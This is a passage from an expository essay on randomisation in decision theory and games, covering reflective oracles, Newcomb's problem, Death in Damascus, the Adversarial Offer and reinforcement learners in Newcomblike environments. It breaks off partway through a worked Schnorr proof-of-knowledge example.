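The existence proof starts with guesses for two lists of probabilities, the probability that the oracle answers yes to each possible query and the probability that each program outputs 1. A half-finished run counts as a separate program.

We then calculate new lists from the guess. A query's new entry is 1 if the program's guessed probability is above the threshold, 0 if it is below, and can be anything from 0 to 1 if the two are equal. A program's new entry depends on its next step. If it halts, the entry is its output. If it takes an ordinary step, the entry is the guess for the state it reaches. If it tosses a coin or queries the oracle, the entry is the average of the guesses for the two possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.

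If the new lists can be the same as the old ones, they describe a reflective oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that such lists exist. The theorem requires the allowed values to form a set without gaps.

The liar program shows why the oracle needs its coin. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers yes to the liar's query. The correct probability of a yes is 1 when x is below ½ and 0 when x is above ½. Plotted against x, it jumps from 1 to 0 at ½ and never meets the diagonal, where the correct probability equals x. Allowing random answers at ½ fills the gap with a vertical line, which the diagonal crosses at height ½.

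Fallenstein and colleagues also give a more elementary proof for some finite sets of queries. They turn the queries into a game and take the oracle's probabilities from one of the game's Nash equilibria. If a program queries the oracle several times, one player's draw can't supply several independent answers, so the game includes extra players who use the same probabilities as the first player but draw separately.

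### If a program could read the oracle's coin

Like mixed-strategy simulation, a query to the oracle reveals only another program's probabilities. In matching pennies, the opponent could send the oracle the same query as the owner's program. If he repeats it and gets both a yes and a no, he knows that the probability he asked about is exactly ½, because otherwise all the answers would be the same. But his answers are independent of the one her program receives in the live run, so he still can't tell which side of the penny it will show.

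Suppose instead that the oracle tossed one coin per query and repeated the result to anyone who sent that query again. By our reasoning, the opponent's program could then send the owner's query, work out which side her program will show, and show the same side. The oracle would still follow its three rules, which concern only the odds, because both programs would show heads half the time. But the owner would lose 1 every round instead of breaking even, and the programs would no longer be playing the equilibrium.

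An oracle that revealed the draw itself would be impossible if programs could ask about their own current run, because a program could ask which action it was about to take and then take the other one. Randomizing the answer wouldn't help, since the program would still read it before acting. Two programs playing matching pennies would have the same problem if each asked for the other's draw, because one would try to match and the other to differ, and no pair of sides does both. A probability of ½ avoids the paradox because it is compatible with either action.

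### NicerBot

In the prisoner's dilemma, programs that best-respond always defect, but a program can also use the oracle to reciprocate. NicerBot cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise cooperates with the same probability as its opponent.

NicerBot can match its opponent's probability of cooperating without running the opponent. One way is to read a random number r between 0 and 1 from its own tape and cooperate if r is below that probability. Suppose the probability is 0.7. If the first binary digit puts r below 0.5, a query at 0.5 shows that the probability is higher than r, so NicerBot cooperates. If the first two digits put r above 0.75, a query at 0.75 shows that the probability is lower than r, so it defects. Otherwise it reads more digits. It needs two digits on average.

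When two NicerBots meet, let a and b be their probabilities of cooperating. Then

a = ε + (1 − ε)b and b = ε + (1 − ε)a.

For any ε above 0, the only solution is a = b = 1, so both always cooperate. Against a program that always defects, NicerBot defects with probability 1 − ε. FairBot defects with the same probability by copying a sampled run, so the same limit on ε applies.

However, ε has a different purpose here, because NicerBot has no chain of nested runs to end. A positive ε rules out oracles that would make both NicerBots defect every time. If both had ε at 0, they would still halt, but any two equal probabilities would solve the equations, including the pair for which both programs always defect.

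With three players, a positive ε may not be enough. Suppose each program cooperates with probability ε, and otherwise cooperates with the probability that both of the others cooperate. If all three cooperate with the same overall probability a, then a = ε + (1 − ε)a², the same equation we found earlier for the chance that a run of a three-player FairBot finishes. For ε below ½, it has two solutions. When ε is 0.1, every program always cooperates under one reflective oracle, but cooperates with probability only 1/9 under another.

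Since NicerBot doesn't run its opponent, the opponent can't behave well just because it detects a simulation. But a player who knew her live tape in advance could exploit NicerBot the same way she could exploit FairBot, because the oracle's probabilities are averages over all random tapes. The model excludes this by treating every coin toss as unpredictable.

### Can anyone compute the answers?

No reflective oracle is computable. If one were, a program could calculate the probability that the oracle answers yes to a query about the program itself, and then do the opposite. Leike and colleagues explain that because this program would toss no coins, its output would be certain and the oracle would have to answer correctly, which the program makes impossible. Estimating the probability from repeated queries doesn't cause this contradiction, because the estimate is random.

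Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable, meaning that an algorithm can produce guesses that converge to the oracle's probabilities, although nobody can tell how close the current guess is. Their algorithm starts with rough answers to the first query, then adds queries one at a time and refines the earlier answers. At each stage, it runs the queried programs for a limited number of steps to check that the answers are consistent. If it can't extend the earlier answers consistently, it goes back and tries different ones. It revises each stage only finitely often, so the answers converge.

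The oracle must also handle programs that may never halt. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever. Under the definition that Kusum (2026) uses in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, the oracle treats the program as outputting 1 with some fixed probability between 0.3 and 0.5, and may answer at random only when asked about exactly that value. For a program that never halts, any value is allowed, even one that no algorithm can approximate. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that some reflective oracles are not even limit computable. They also construct limit-computable ones for programs with more than two possible outputs.

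Wyeth and colleagues apply the oracle to repeated matching pennies between players who don't know each other's programs. Each player assigns some prior probability to every strategy that a program with the oracle can carry out, learns from the other's moves and best-responds. The players come close to an equilibrium, and if they care very little about future rounds, each shows heads about half the time.

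One objection is that such a player randomises only when both sides have exactly the same expected payoff. Foster and Young proved in 2001 that small random changes to the payoffs give an exact tie probability zero. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their model doesn't allow changes by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can create exact ties through the probabilities it assigns to programs that don't halt.

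They find it harder to justify the assumption that all players use the same oracle, though they suggest it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Computing power is another obstacle. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes limit computability as an advantage because it gives an idealised agent an algorithm that its user can stop at any time for a provisional answer. But the paper notes that the agent is still a model with unlimited computing power.

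An approximation would also need a source of random bits, because the algorithm by Leike and colleagues calculates only the probabilities of the oracle's answers. If those bits came from a pseudorandom generator whose seed the opponent knew, the opponent could predict the actual answers.

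## Newcomb's problem: what the predictor does about a chooser who flips a coin

A reflective oracle gives the probabilities of a program's possible outputs, but not the output of a particular run. The predictor in Newcomb's problem, a philosophical thought experiment, has a harder task because it must predict what a person will actually do, and the person may decide by flipping a coin.

The chooser has two boxes. A transparent one contains $1,000, and an opaque one contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Earlier, the predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to one-box, and left the box empty if it expected her to two-box. She knows all this and that the predictor is highly accurate. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) notes that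 the predictor needn't be perfect.

The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it from a mutual friend at a party, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), and published it in 1969. Martin Gardner wrote about it in Scientific American in July 1973 and March 1974. Most of the second column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, is Nozick's reply to readers' letters. Of the first 148 letters, 89 were for taking one box and 37 for taking both.

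Many of the one-boxers had calculated their expected winnings. If the predictor is right with probability a, one-boxing earns $1,000,000a on average and two-boxing earns $1,000,000(1 − a) + $1,000, so one-boxing earns more when a exceeds 0.5005. The two-boxers replied that the million is either already in the box or it isn't, and that taking both boxes adds $1,000 either way.

### Nozick's rule about coins

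Suppose the chooser tosses a fair coin after the predictor has left. If the predictor can't foresee the result, it will be right half the time whatever it predicts, just below the 0.5005 accuracy that one-boxers need. No such predictor could keep a near-perfect record against people who chose this way.

Nozick specified in a footnote that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the chooser to randomise consciously, for example by flipping a coin or letting the choice depend on whether the next object she happens to see is blue. The predictor then only has to foresee that she will randomise, not how the coin will land or what colour the object will be.

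The rule also answers part of an objection from the physicist George Fredericks, one of Gardner's readers. He argued that the predictor would have to know about every light signal that would reach the chooser's eyes, and so would need information that travelled faster than light. Under Nozick's rule, the predictor doesn't need this information if the chooser plans to decide by what she sees, but may still need it if she changes her mind because of something she sees by chance.

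The 1974 column drops the word "consciously" and has the predictor leave the box empty if it expects the chooser to base her choice "on some random event". The omission could matter to someone who means to one-box but has a slightly unreliable brain. If any influence of chance counted, a person with a 99.9% chance of one-boxing would find the box empty.

Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* objects that Nozick's rule "violates algorithm-independence", the principle that what a chooser gets should depend on what she chooses, not on how she chooses it. Under the rule, two people can both take only the opaque box, yet one gets a million and the other gets nothing because she tossed a coin. It suggests that the predictor should foresee coin flips instead. Leslie (1991) had already described such a predictor. His chooser has faced the boxes twenty thousand times, often choosing as randomly as he could,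 and each time a note in the opaque box, signed "Professor Laplace", has correctly stated his choice.

Under Nozick's rule, the time of the toss also matters. If the chooser tosses her coin a week before the prediction and makes up her mind accordingly, she has already decided when the predictor examines her, and the rule arguably no longer applies. In that case, by our calculation, she averages $500,500, compared with $500 if she tosses the coin in front of the boxes.

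### Four predictors

To see how much depends on the predictor's treatment of coins, let the chooser one-box with probability p. The following comparison is ours.

The first predictor foresees the draw, as Professor Laplace does. The chooser gets $1,000,000 when she one-boxes and $1,000 when she two-boxes, so she averages

1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p).

The second predictor knows p, the probability that the chooser takes only the opaque box, but not the result of the draw, so it predicts whichever choice is more likely. If p is above one half, it always fills the opaque box, and the chooser averages 1,000,000 + 1,000(1 − p). If p is below one half, it always leaves that box empty, and she averages 1,000(1 − p).

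The third predictor also knows only p, but follows Nozick's rule. Unless p is exactly 1, the predictor leaves the box empty and the chooser averages 1,000(1 − p).

The fourth predictor runs a copy of the chooser with new coin flips and fills the box if the copy one-boxes. The box is then full with probability p, regardless of the chooser's own flips. The table shows her average winnings in dollars.

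| p | Foresees the draw | Bets on the likelier act | Follows Nozick's rule | Runs a copy on new coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.49 | 490,510 | 510 | 510 | 490,510 |
| 0.51 | 510,490 | 1,000,490 | 490 | 510,490 |
| 0.9 | 900,100 | 1,000,100 | 100 | 900,100 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only the second predictor gives her a reason to toss a coin. At p = 0.51 she makes $490 more on average than a reliable one-boxer, and she can increase this to almost $500 by moving p closer to one half. If the predictor leaves the box empty at exactly one half, she has no best choice of p, because she can always move a little closer. Nozick's rule removes this advantage. The second and third predictors have the same information about her, but at p = 0.51 the second puts a million dollars in the box and the third leaves it empty.

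The first and fourth predictors give the same averages because the payoff, as in the prisoner's dilemma, is a sum of separate amounts. The million depends only on the prediction, and the thousand depends only on her act. The individual outcomes differ, though. With a fair coin, the first predictor leaves her with either $1,000 or $1,000,000. The fourth can also leave her with nothing, if the copy two-boxes and she one-boxes, or with $1,001,000, if the copy one-boxes and she two-boxes. Under the fourth predictor, each of the four outcomes has probability ¼.

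The fourth predictor is right with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 82% at p = 0.9 and 50% for a fair coin. It can have a near-perfect record only if most of the choosers it predicts hardly randomise.

A milder version of Nozick's rule would put a share of the million, equal to p, in the box. This too gives the chooser the same average payoff as she would get if the predictor foresaw the draw. A chooser who tossed a fair coin would leave with $500,000 or $501,000, so she wouldn't lose the whole million for using a coin, but she would have no reason to use one.

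### Running more than one copy

A predictor that runs several copies of the chooser needs a rule for when they disagree. If it goes by the majority, it behaves more like the second predictor as it runs more copies, and the chooser can gain by randomising. With three copies, we calculate that her best plan is to two-box about once in 6,000 times, which gains her 8 cents on average. With 101 copies, it is to two-box about 30% of the time, which gains her about $287.

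A predictor that fills the box only when every copy one-boxes comes closer to Nozick's rule. If it runs n copies of a chooser who one-boxes with probability p, the box is full with probability pⁿ. With a thousand copies, a chooser with p = 0.99 averages about $53, because at least one copy will almost certainly two-box. But a chooser who two-boxes only once in ten thousand times still finds the million 90% of the time. To apply Nozick's rule exactly, the predictor must read the probabilities from the chooser's program or brain.

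### What a learning program does

The first and fourth predictors pay the same on average for every p, but a program that learns from experience will respond to them in opposite ways. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study programs that keep estimates of what each action earns and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. In their environments, the reward can depend on the program's action and also on its policy, meaning the probabilities with which it picks its actions.

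Their example is a self-driving car. A company could test careful driving by having the car pick a careful or an aggressive style at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style the car has picked, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day, and careful driving may come out ahead. But if the company then makes all its cars careful, other drivers will learn this and start cutting them off. The daily experiment couldn't measure this effect, because other drivers respond to how the car usually drives and not to the style it picked that day.

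In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. The opaque box is full with probability p, the program's probability of one-boxing, independently of what the program does this time, as with our fourth predictor. One-boxing earns 10p on average and two-boxing earns 10p + 5. The policy earns 5 + 5p on average, so the best policy is always to one-box. Yet at any given p, the program calculates that two-boxing earns 5 more.

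With the original amounts, a program that one-boxes 90% of the time earns $900,000 on average when it one-boxes and $901,000 when it two-boxes. It therefore shifts towards two-boxing, which lowers the averages to, say, $800,000 and $801,000. Two-boxing still earns more, so the program keeps shifting until it always two-boxes and gets $1,000. If the predictor foresaw the draw, one-boxing would earn $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, and the program would learn to one-box.

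Bell and colleagues' main result covers all such environments. If the program's estimates become accurate and it ends up choosing only the actions with the highest estimates, it can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy. A policy is ratifiable if every action it uses is the best available, given that the program is following that policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to two-box every time.

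"Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments" proves that a ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards change continuously with the program's probabilities, as they do when a predictor samples copies of the program. But a learning program may never reach such a policy. In one experiment, a program plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who picks each action with the same probability as the program does. A win scores 1 and a loss scores −10. One common type of learner drifted from action to action in longer and longer cycles, and the paper conjectures that it never settles down. By our calculation, the only ratifiable policy, playing each action a third of the time, averages −3, while always playing rock would draw every game and score 0.

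Bell and colleagues note that if the predictor foresees the action itself with some fixed accuracy, the problem becomes an ordinary one for a learning program. They consider their version more realistic for AI, because a program can at least act pseudo-randomly, while anyone with its source code may be able to work out the odds of each action. This assumes the predictor doesn't have the seed. If it did, it could foresee the draw, and the program would learn to one-box.

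In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues also let the environment simulate the program and respond to what it would do in hypothetical situations. They argue that a program can do well across many such environments only if it reflects on its own behaviour, and they propose measuring this ability by its average performance.

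### Bits that nobody can copy

Each of these predictors needs the result of the chooser's coin flip, her probability of making each choice, or a copy of her to run. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, asks whether the laws of physics would let anyone obtain these.

Aaronson points out that a person can base her choice on anything she likes, such as whether an obscure childhood friend's name has an even number of letters. A reliable predictor would therefore have to know her in such detail that it was, in effect, running a second copy of her. He uses this to defend one-boxing, arguing that while she is deciding, she can't be sure that she isn't the copy, and if she is, her decision causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty.

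But the copy needn't make the same choice if she decides by measuring a quantum particle. Aaronson argues that such a measurement has no result for a predictor to discover in advance, and that experiments support this. In one game, two players are too far apart to exchange messages. A referee sends each of them a random bit, and each answers with a bit. To win, they must give different answers if both received a 1, and the same answer otherwise. Players who fix their answers beforehand can win at most 75% of the time, for example by always answering 0, while players who measure a pair of entangled particles can win about 85% of the time.

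Two devices that keep winning 85% of the time therefore can't be reading their answers from a list, so nobody can have known the answers in advance. This test is stronger than looking for patterns in the output, because a generator with a known seed can pass a pattern test. Cryptographers can use it to turn a few random bits into many more, but they need those first few bits and must assume that the devices can't secretly coordinate. The physicist Gerard 't Hooft has suggested that nature may contain such hidden coordination. Aaronson replies that this kind of conspiracy explains nothing, because it could explain any possible observation.

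Professor Laplace can't predict a quantum coin, but our other three predictors could still know that its odds are even, or run a copy of the chooser that uses a new coin. Aaronson is more interested in what economists call Knightian uncertainty, in which even the odds are unknown. He suggests that some bits in nature might be uncertain in this way, and calls them freebits.

A freebit would have to be a qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit. A predictor could measure an ordinary bit without disturbing it and give the value to its copy of the chooser. A qubit's state depends on continuous quantities, but measuring it yields only one bit and destroys the rest of the information. By the no-cloning theorem, no physical process can duplicate a qubit in an unknown state. The predictor therefore can't give the copy the same qubit without taking it from the chooser.

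This protects the qubit only if the predictor can't find out how the qubit was produced. If a photon came from a laser in the next room, the predictor could study the laser instead. Aaronson therefore requires that a freebit's history lead back to the beginning of the universe without passing through anything large enough to measure without disturbing it. The freebit would also have to affect a decision, perhaps as a photon that makes a nerve cell fire by shifting a few molecules near it.

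Nobody knows whether such qubits exist. Aaronson considers light left over from the early universe, which constantly reaches the Earth, as a source, but sees two problems. The hot gas that emitted this light, about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, may itself have been measurable. Also, a person deep in a mine would receive none of the light, and it seems odd that going underground should make her predictable. Aaronson is himself sceptical of the whole picture, and says it would be false if every qubit turned out to have a measurable origin.

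One critic objected that using the no-cloning theorem here is overkill, since brains are hard enough to copy without it. Aaronson replies that future technology might overcome any merely practical difficulty. Others argue that a rational person can assign a probability to everything, because the bets she accepts reveal it. Aaronson answers that a rational person may refuse both sides of a bet, and that two rational people may start from different probabilities.

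Aaronson cites an experiment in which researchers used brain scans to predict which of two buttons a person would press, at least four seconds ahead and with about 60% accuracy. He thinks this accuracy is too low to threaten anyone's freedom. But if the predictor in Newcomb's problem were right 60% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers, one-boxing would be worth $600,000 on average and two-boxing $401,000.

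Trying to be random in one's head doesn't help much either. Aaronson wrote a simple program that guessed which of two keys a person would press next, using only the earlier presses, and it was right about 70% of the time. A chooser who wants to be unpredictable needs to let a real coin decide, or a freebit if freebits exist.

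## Death in Damascus: what an unpredictable coin is worth against a hostile predictor

In Newcomb's problem, the chooser usually does best by being predictable, because the predictor pays her for it. A coin is much more useful to someone whose predictor is trying to catch her.

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, tell the story of a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo by camel, and Death finds him there the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, traces versions of the story back to the ninth century, and thinks it is probably older.

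Gibbard and Harper turn the story into a decision problem. Death works from an appointment book, which he fills in weeks ahead using highly reliable predictions. The man dies if the book lists the city he is in tomorrow, and survives if it lists the other one. He knows all this, and must choose between staying in Damascus and going to Aleppo.

Death in Damascus is a game of matching pennies in which Death tries to match. Suppose his predictions are right 99% of the time. A traveller who chooses a city herself has a 1% chance of surviving. If she lets a fair coin decide and Death can't predict how it lands, she has a 50% chance, whichever city is in his appointment book. If he predicts coins as well as he predicts decisions, her chance is 1% again.

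Death could also punish the man for tossing a coin, as Nozick's predictor does. Armendt mentions a version by the philosopher Paul Weirich in which Death knows if the man has randomised and breaks off other appointments to find him wherever he is. Tossing a coin is then worse than choosing a city without one.

### Why causal decision theory won't pay for the coin

Evidential decision theory rates an act by how well you would expect things to go, given that you do it. Causal decision theory rates an act by what it would cause, holding fixed your present beliefs about everything the act can't influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes this as a contrast between how auspicious an act is and how effective it is. In Newcomb's problem, evidential decision theory recommends taking one box, and causal decision theory recommends both.

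In "Dicing with Death" (2014), the philosopher Arif Ahmed used an unpredictable coin to argue against causal decision theory. A merchant offers, for a small fee, to toss a coin that will decide where the traveller goes. Death may have predicted whether she will accept, but he can't foresee how the coin will land. Lu's *On Dicing with Death* reproduces Ahmed's calculation, in which survival is worth 10 and death 0. We set the fee at 0.1.

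Let x be the probability the traveller assigns to Death being in Aleppo. Causal decision theory then gives these values:

- going to Aleppo: 10(1 − x)
- staying in Damascus: 10x
- buying the coin: 5 − 0.1 = 4.9

The first two add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. The better city therefore always seems to offer at least an even chance of survival, while the coin offers exactly an even chance and costs money. So causal decision theory never recommends the coin, however small the fee.

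Evidential decision theory takes into account that Death is probably in whichever city she chooses. If Death's predictions are 99% accurate, the theory values either city at 0.1 and the coin at 4.9. About 500 of every thousand travellers who buy the coin survive, compared with about 10 of every thousand who refuse it.

Lu breaks Ahmed's argument down into three premises:

1. Causal decision theory doesn't recommend buying the coin.
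2. Buying the coin is the only rational choice.
3. A theory that fails to recommend the only rational choice here can't be the correct theory.

It follows that causal decision theory isn't the correct theory. Lu accepts the first premise, which the calculation establishes, and disputes the other two.

### Randomising without the merchant

One of Lu's replies is that the traveller needn't pay, because she can toss a coin of her own or choose at random in her head. Causal decision theory may even lead her to do this. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) gives an example in which her life is worth $1,000, going to Aleppo costs $1 and Death is never wrong. If she starts out 90% sure she will stay in Damascus, she thinks Death is 90% likely to be there. Staying is then worth $100 to her and leaving $899.

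This makes her more inclined to leave, but the more inclined she is to leave, the more she expects Death to be in Aleppo. If she adjusts her beliefs gradually, she ends up 50.05% sure that she will stay, at which point staying and leaving are each worth $499.50.

Causal decision theorists disagree about what she should do next. Harper thought she should choose at random with these probabilities, while James Joyce allows her to pick either city. Soares and Levinstein assume she tosses what they call a "pseudo-random" mental coin with the right bias. She can't predict how it will land, but Death can, so she dies every time.

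So a free coin can replace the merchant's only if Death can't predict it. A blog post with the same title as Ahmed's paper, *Dicing with death*, works through the possibilities, and the table shows the average payoffs it gives. The tie-break is whatever settles the choice for a traveller undecided between the two cities.

| What Death can foresee | Causal decision theory | Evidential decision theory |
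|---|---|---|
| Neither the merchant's coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 minus the fee |
| Only the merchant's coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 5 minus the fee |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Causal decision theory does better in the first two rows, but the comparison is uneven because the causal theorist gets a free random tie-break, while the evidential theorist must pick a city or pay the merchant. If she could also let her own tie-break decide, she would, and she would average 5 as well. That leaves the third row, which is Ahmed's case.

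The post denies that causal decision theory recommends indecision in that case. If the traveller is undecided and knows that Death has foreseen her tie-break, she expects to die, so going straight to either city looks better than staying undecided. But if she leans towards one city, the other looks better. She cannot settle on the coin either, because once she is sure she will buy it, she thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, and going straight to Aleppo would save the fee.

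No choice is stable, so the theory may have nothing to recommend. The post suggests that the theory might need an extra rule for such cases, and notes that buying the coin is the best of the unstable choices if she ranks them by what she would expect from each. Such a rule would save most of the travellers who can be saved, but it would be an addition to the theory Ahmed attacked.

To make refusing the coin seem less strange, the post imagines that the merchant demands both of the traveller's arms for it. A traveller who was sure she would buy the coin might reason that she had the same even chance of surviving without it, and keep her arms. But if Death predicts people who reason this way as well as he predicts everyone else, they survive only 1% of the time.

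Lu doubts that Death could foresee the tie-break. Lu's reasons are that nobody has a record of meeting Death, so past behaviour is a poor guide, and that simulating the traveller's reasoning would take him only as far as the tie. Lu is right if she breaks the tie with something Death can't copy. But Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, point out that a person might break ties by alphabetical order, and that anyone who has the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly. So Death may be able to predict the traveller's choice even if she can't.

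### Two goalkeepers

Lu also argues that the traveller should refuse the coin even if she has no other way to randomise. Suppose you are taking a penalty kick against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of penalties by reading tiny movements in the kicker's muscles and face. You have a gadget that makes your leg kick left or right at random, but it leaves a small scar on your hand. You should clearly use it, because reading your movements would no longer help him.

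A second goalkeeper is just as successful, but he picks a side when you step onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget wouldn't help you against this goalkeeper, because the goalkeeper has already chosen a side, and that Death is like him.

If the second goalkeeper saves 99% of ordinary kicks and can't predict the gadget, players who use it score half the time and the others score 1% of the time. The gadget may seem pointless because such a goalkeeper is hard to believe in. If he could only guess with his eyes closed, every player would score half the time and the gadget would be useless, but he would no longer save 99% of ordinary kicks. The example is therefore a reason to doubt that Death's record is possible, but not a reason to refuse the coin if it is possible.

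Lu's last defence is that Death has put the traveller in a bad situation, and that rationality requires only that she do the best she can in it. Causal decision theorists similarly defend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since the second box always adds $1,000.

The defence is weaker in Death in Damascus. If the traveller goes to Aleppo and Death is there, staying in Damascus would have saved her, and the coin would have given her an even chance of surviving. So in 99 cases out of 100, a traveller who refuses the coin makes the worst choice available, given where Death actually is. She can still say that she couldn't have known which city to avoid, but she could have bought the coin without knowing that.

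Another approach appeals to risk aversion, which Solomon uses in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* to defend causal decision theory in some related puzzles. Solomon concedes that Ahmed's example shows risk aversion can't be a complete answer. One difficulty, we think, is that a traveller who considers Death equally likely to be in either city sees the same risk in going to Aleppo as in tossing the coin, and the coin costs more.

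### An offer the buyer can refuse

The traveller can't escape Death's appointment, but the buyer in Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer can decline to buy. A seller offers him two boxes for $1 each, and he may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 75%.

Causal decision theory starts from the buyer's beliefs about what is already in the boxes. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities he assigns to her having predicted that he would buy the first or the second box, and p₀ the probability that she predicted he would buy neither. The first box is full with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box is full with probability ½ or more. Its estimated value is at least

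½ × $3 − $1 = +$0.50,

so he buys it.

But whichever box he buys, the seller has predicted his choice 75% of the time and left that box empty. His actual average is

¼ × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

Over a thousand sales, the seller makes about $250. A buyer who follows evidential decision theory uses the second calculation and buys nothing. Even the causal buyer agrees with the seller once he has paid, because he then knows which box he chose and values it at 75 cents.

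Oesterheld and Conitzer also show how the seller can guarantee herself a profit. On Monday, after making her prediction, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer can't commit himself to buying nothing on Tuesday, and he knows that if he refuses Monday's offer, he will buy a box and lose 25 cents on average. He therefore pays, although he could have kept his money by refusing both offers.

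### If the buyer has a coin

The scheme assumes that the seller can predict any source of randomness the buyer has. Suppose instead that he chooses a box by flipping a fair coin, and she can't predict how it will land. At least one box is full, so he has at least a 50% chance of picking a full one and makes at least 50 cents on average. If she predicted that he would buy nothing, both boxes are full and he makes $2.

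More generally, if the seller has probability a of correctly predicting which box the buyer will choose, that box is full with probability 1 − a, and the buyer gains an average of 3(1 − a) − 1 dollars. The table compares this with the traveller's chance of survival when Death is equally accurate.

| How often the predictor is right | Traveller survives | Buyer's average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | +$0.50 |
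| 60% | 40% | +$0.20 |
| 66.7% | 33.3% | $0 |
| 75% | 25% | −$0.25 |
| 99% | 1% | −$0.97 |

The buyer therefore still profits on average with a coin the seller can partly predict, as long as the seller is right less than two thirds of the time. But a seller who is right 51% of the time can put $2.02 in a box instead of $3. Under causal decision theory, one of the boxes is still worth at least a cent more than its price, but the buyer loses about a cent on average.

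Few people are unpredictable enough to avoid this without a coin. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

A causal buyer who has an unpredictable coin may not use it. He never expects tossing it to do better than taking the box he thinks is better, so he has no reason to toss it unless both look equally good, and even then he may break the tie some other way. If the seller always added a cent to the first box, the buyer might not see a tie. An evidential buyer would turn down the boxes if he had to choose for himself, but would buy one if the coin could choose for him.

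The seller may also guard against coins by leaving both boxes empty if she predicts that the buyer will randomise, so that he would lose his dollar. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that the decision to consult a coin should be as predictable as any other. The seller's rule doesn't reliably exploit a causal buyer, though, because he may suspect that the boxes are empty and refuse to buy.

A seller who can watch the buyer choose can do better by filling the boxes as before, then emptying them if she sees him toss a coin. Tossing the coin would now cause him to lose, so he won't do it if he follows causal decision theory. He buys a box without tossing a coin and again loses 25 cents on average.

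### Changing the theory

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several ways to repair causal decision theory, including requiring a ratifiable choice, one that still looks best to the buyer once he knows he will make it. If he has an unpredictable coin, his only ratifiable choice is to let it decide, and he makes money. But if the seller leaves the boxes empty whenever she predicts that he will randomise, he has no ratifiable choice. Bell and colleagues' proof that a ratifiable choice exists doesn't apply here, because even slight randomising makes the reward drop abruptly.

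Another repair is to have the buyer follow the plan he would have chosen on Monday. This saves him the 20 cents, but he still loses money in the original offer, where he makes only one decision.

A third approach is to let him keep several sets of probabilities and judge each option by the set that makes it look worst. He might have one set in which the first box is probably empty and another in which the second is. Neither box then looks worth a dollar, so he buys nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that someone who follows this version of the theory still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

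By our calculation, it also buys the merchant's coin in Damascus. Suppose one of the traveller's sets of probabilities gives a 99% chance that Death is in Aleppo and the other gives a 99% chance that he is in Damascus. Going to either city is then worth 0.1 at worst. The coin is worth 4.9 under both sets, because it gives her an even chance of avoiding Death wherever he is. The same reasoning would lead the buyer in the Adversarial Offer to use an unpredictable coin, as long as the seller didn't punish him for it.

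Some philosophers object that a rational person should always accept at least one of two complementary bets, such as a bet on each box when at least one must be full. The cautious buyer without a coin refuses both. The orthodox causal buyer accepts at least one, and so loses 25 cents on average.

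## Cryptographic provers that can be rerun on the same random bits

In cryptography, an opponent who can neither predict nor read a program's random bits can sometimes still beat it by making it use the same bits twice. Death, by contrast, has to predict the traveller's coin to catch her. The programs at risk are those that prove who their owner is, such as the program on a smartcard.

### Proving that you know a number

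In a *proof of knowledge*, a prover convinces a verifier that it knows a secret without revealing it. Claus Schnorr published one of the simplest in 1991. It relies on modular arithmetic, where raising a number to a power is easy, but working out the power from the result is believed to be infeasible when the numbers are large.

As a small example, suppose the prover's secret is 7. Its public key is 13, the remainder when 2⁷ is divided by 23. Since 2¹¹ leaves remainder 1, the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps, so the prover can work with exponents modulo 11.

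1. The prover picks a random value, here 4, and sends 2⁴ modulo 23, which is 16.
2. The verifier picks a random challenge from 0 to 10, here 2.
3. The prover answers with the random value plus the challenge times the secret, modulo 11. This is 4 + 2 × 7 = 18, which leaves 7.
4. The verifier checks that 2 to the power of the answer equals the first number times the public key to the power of the challenge, modulo 23. Here 2⁷ and 16 × 13² both leave 13, so he accepts.

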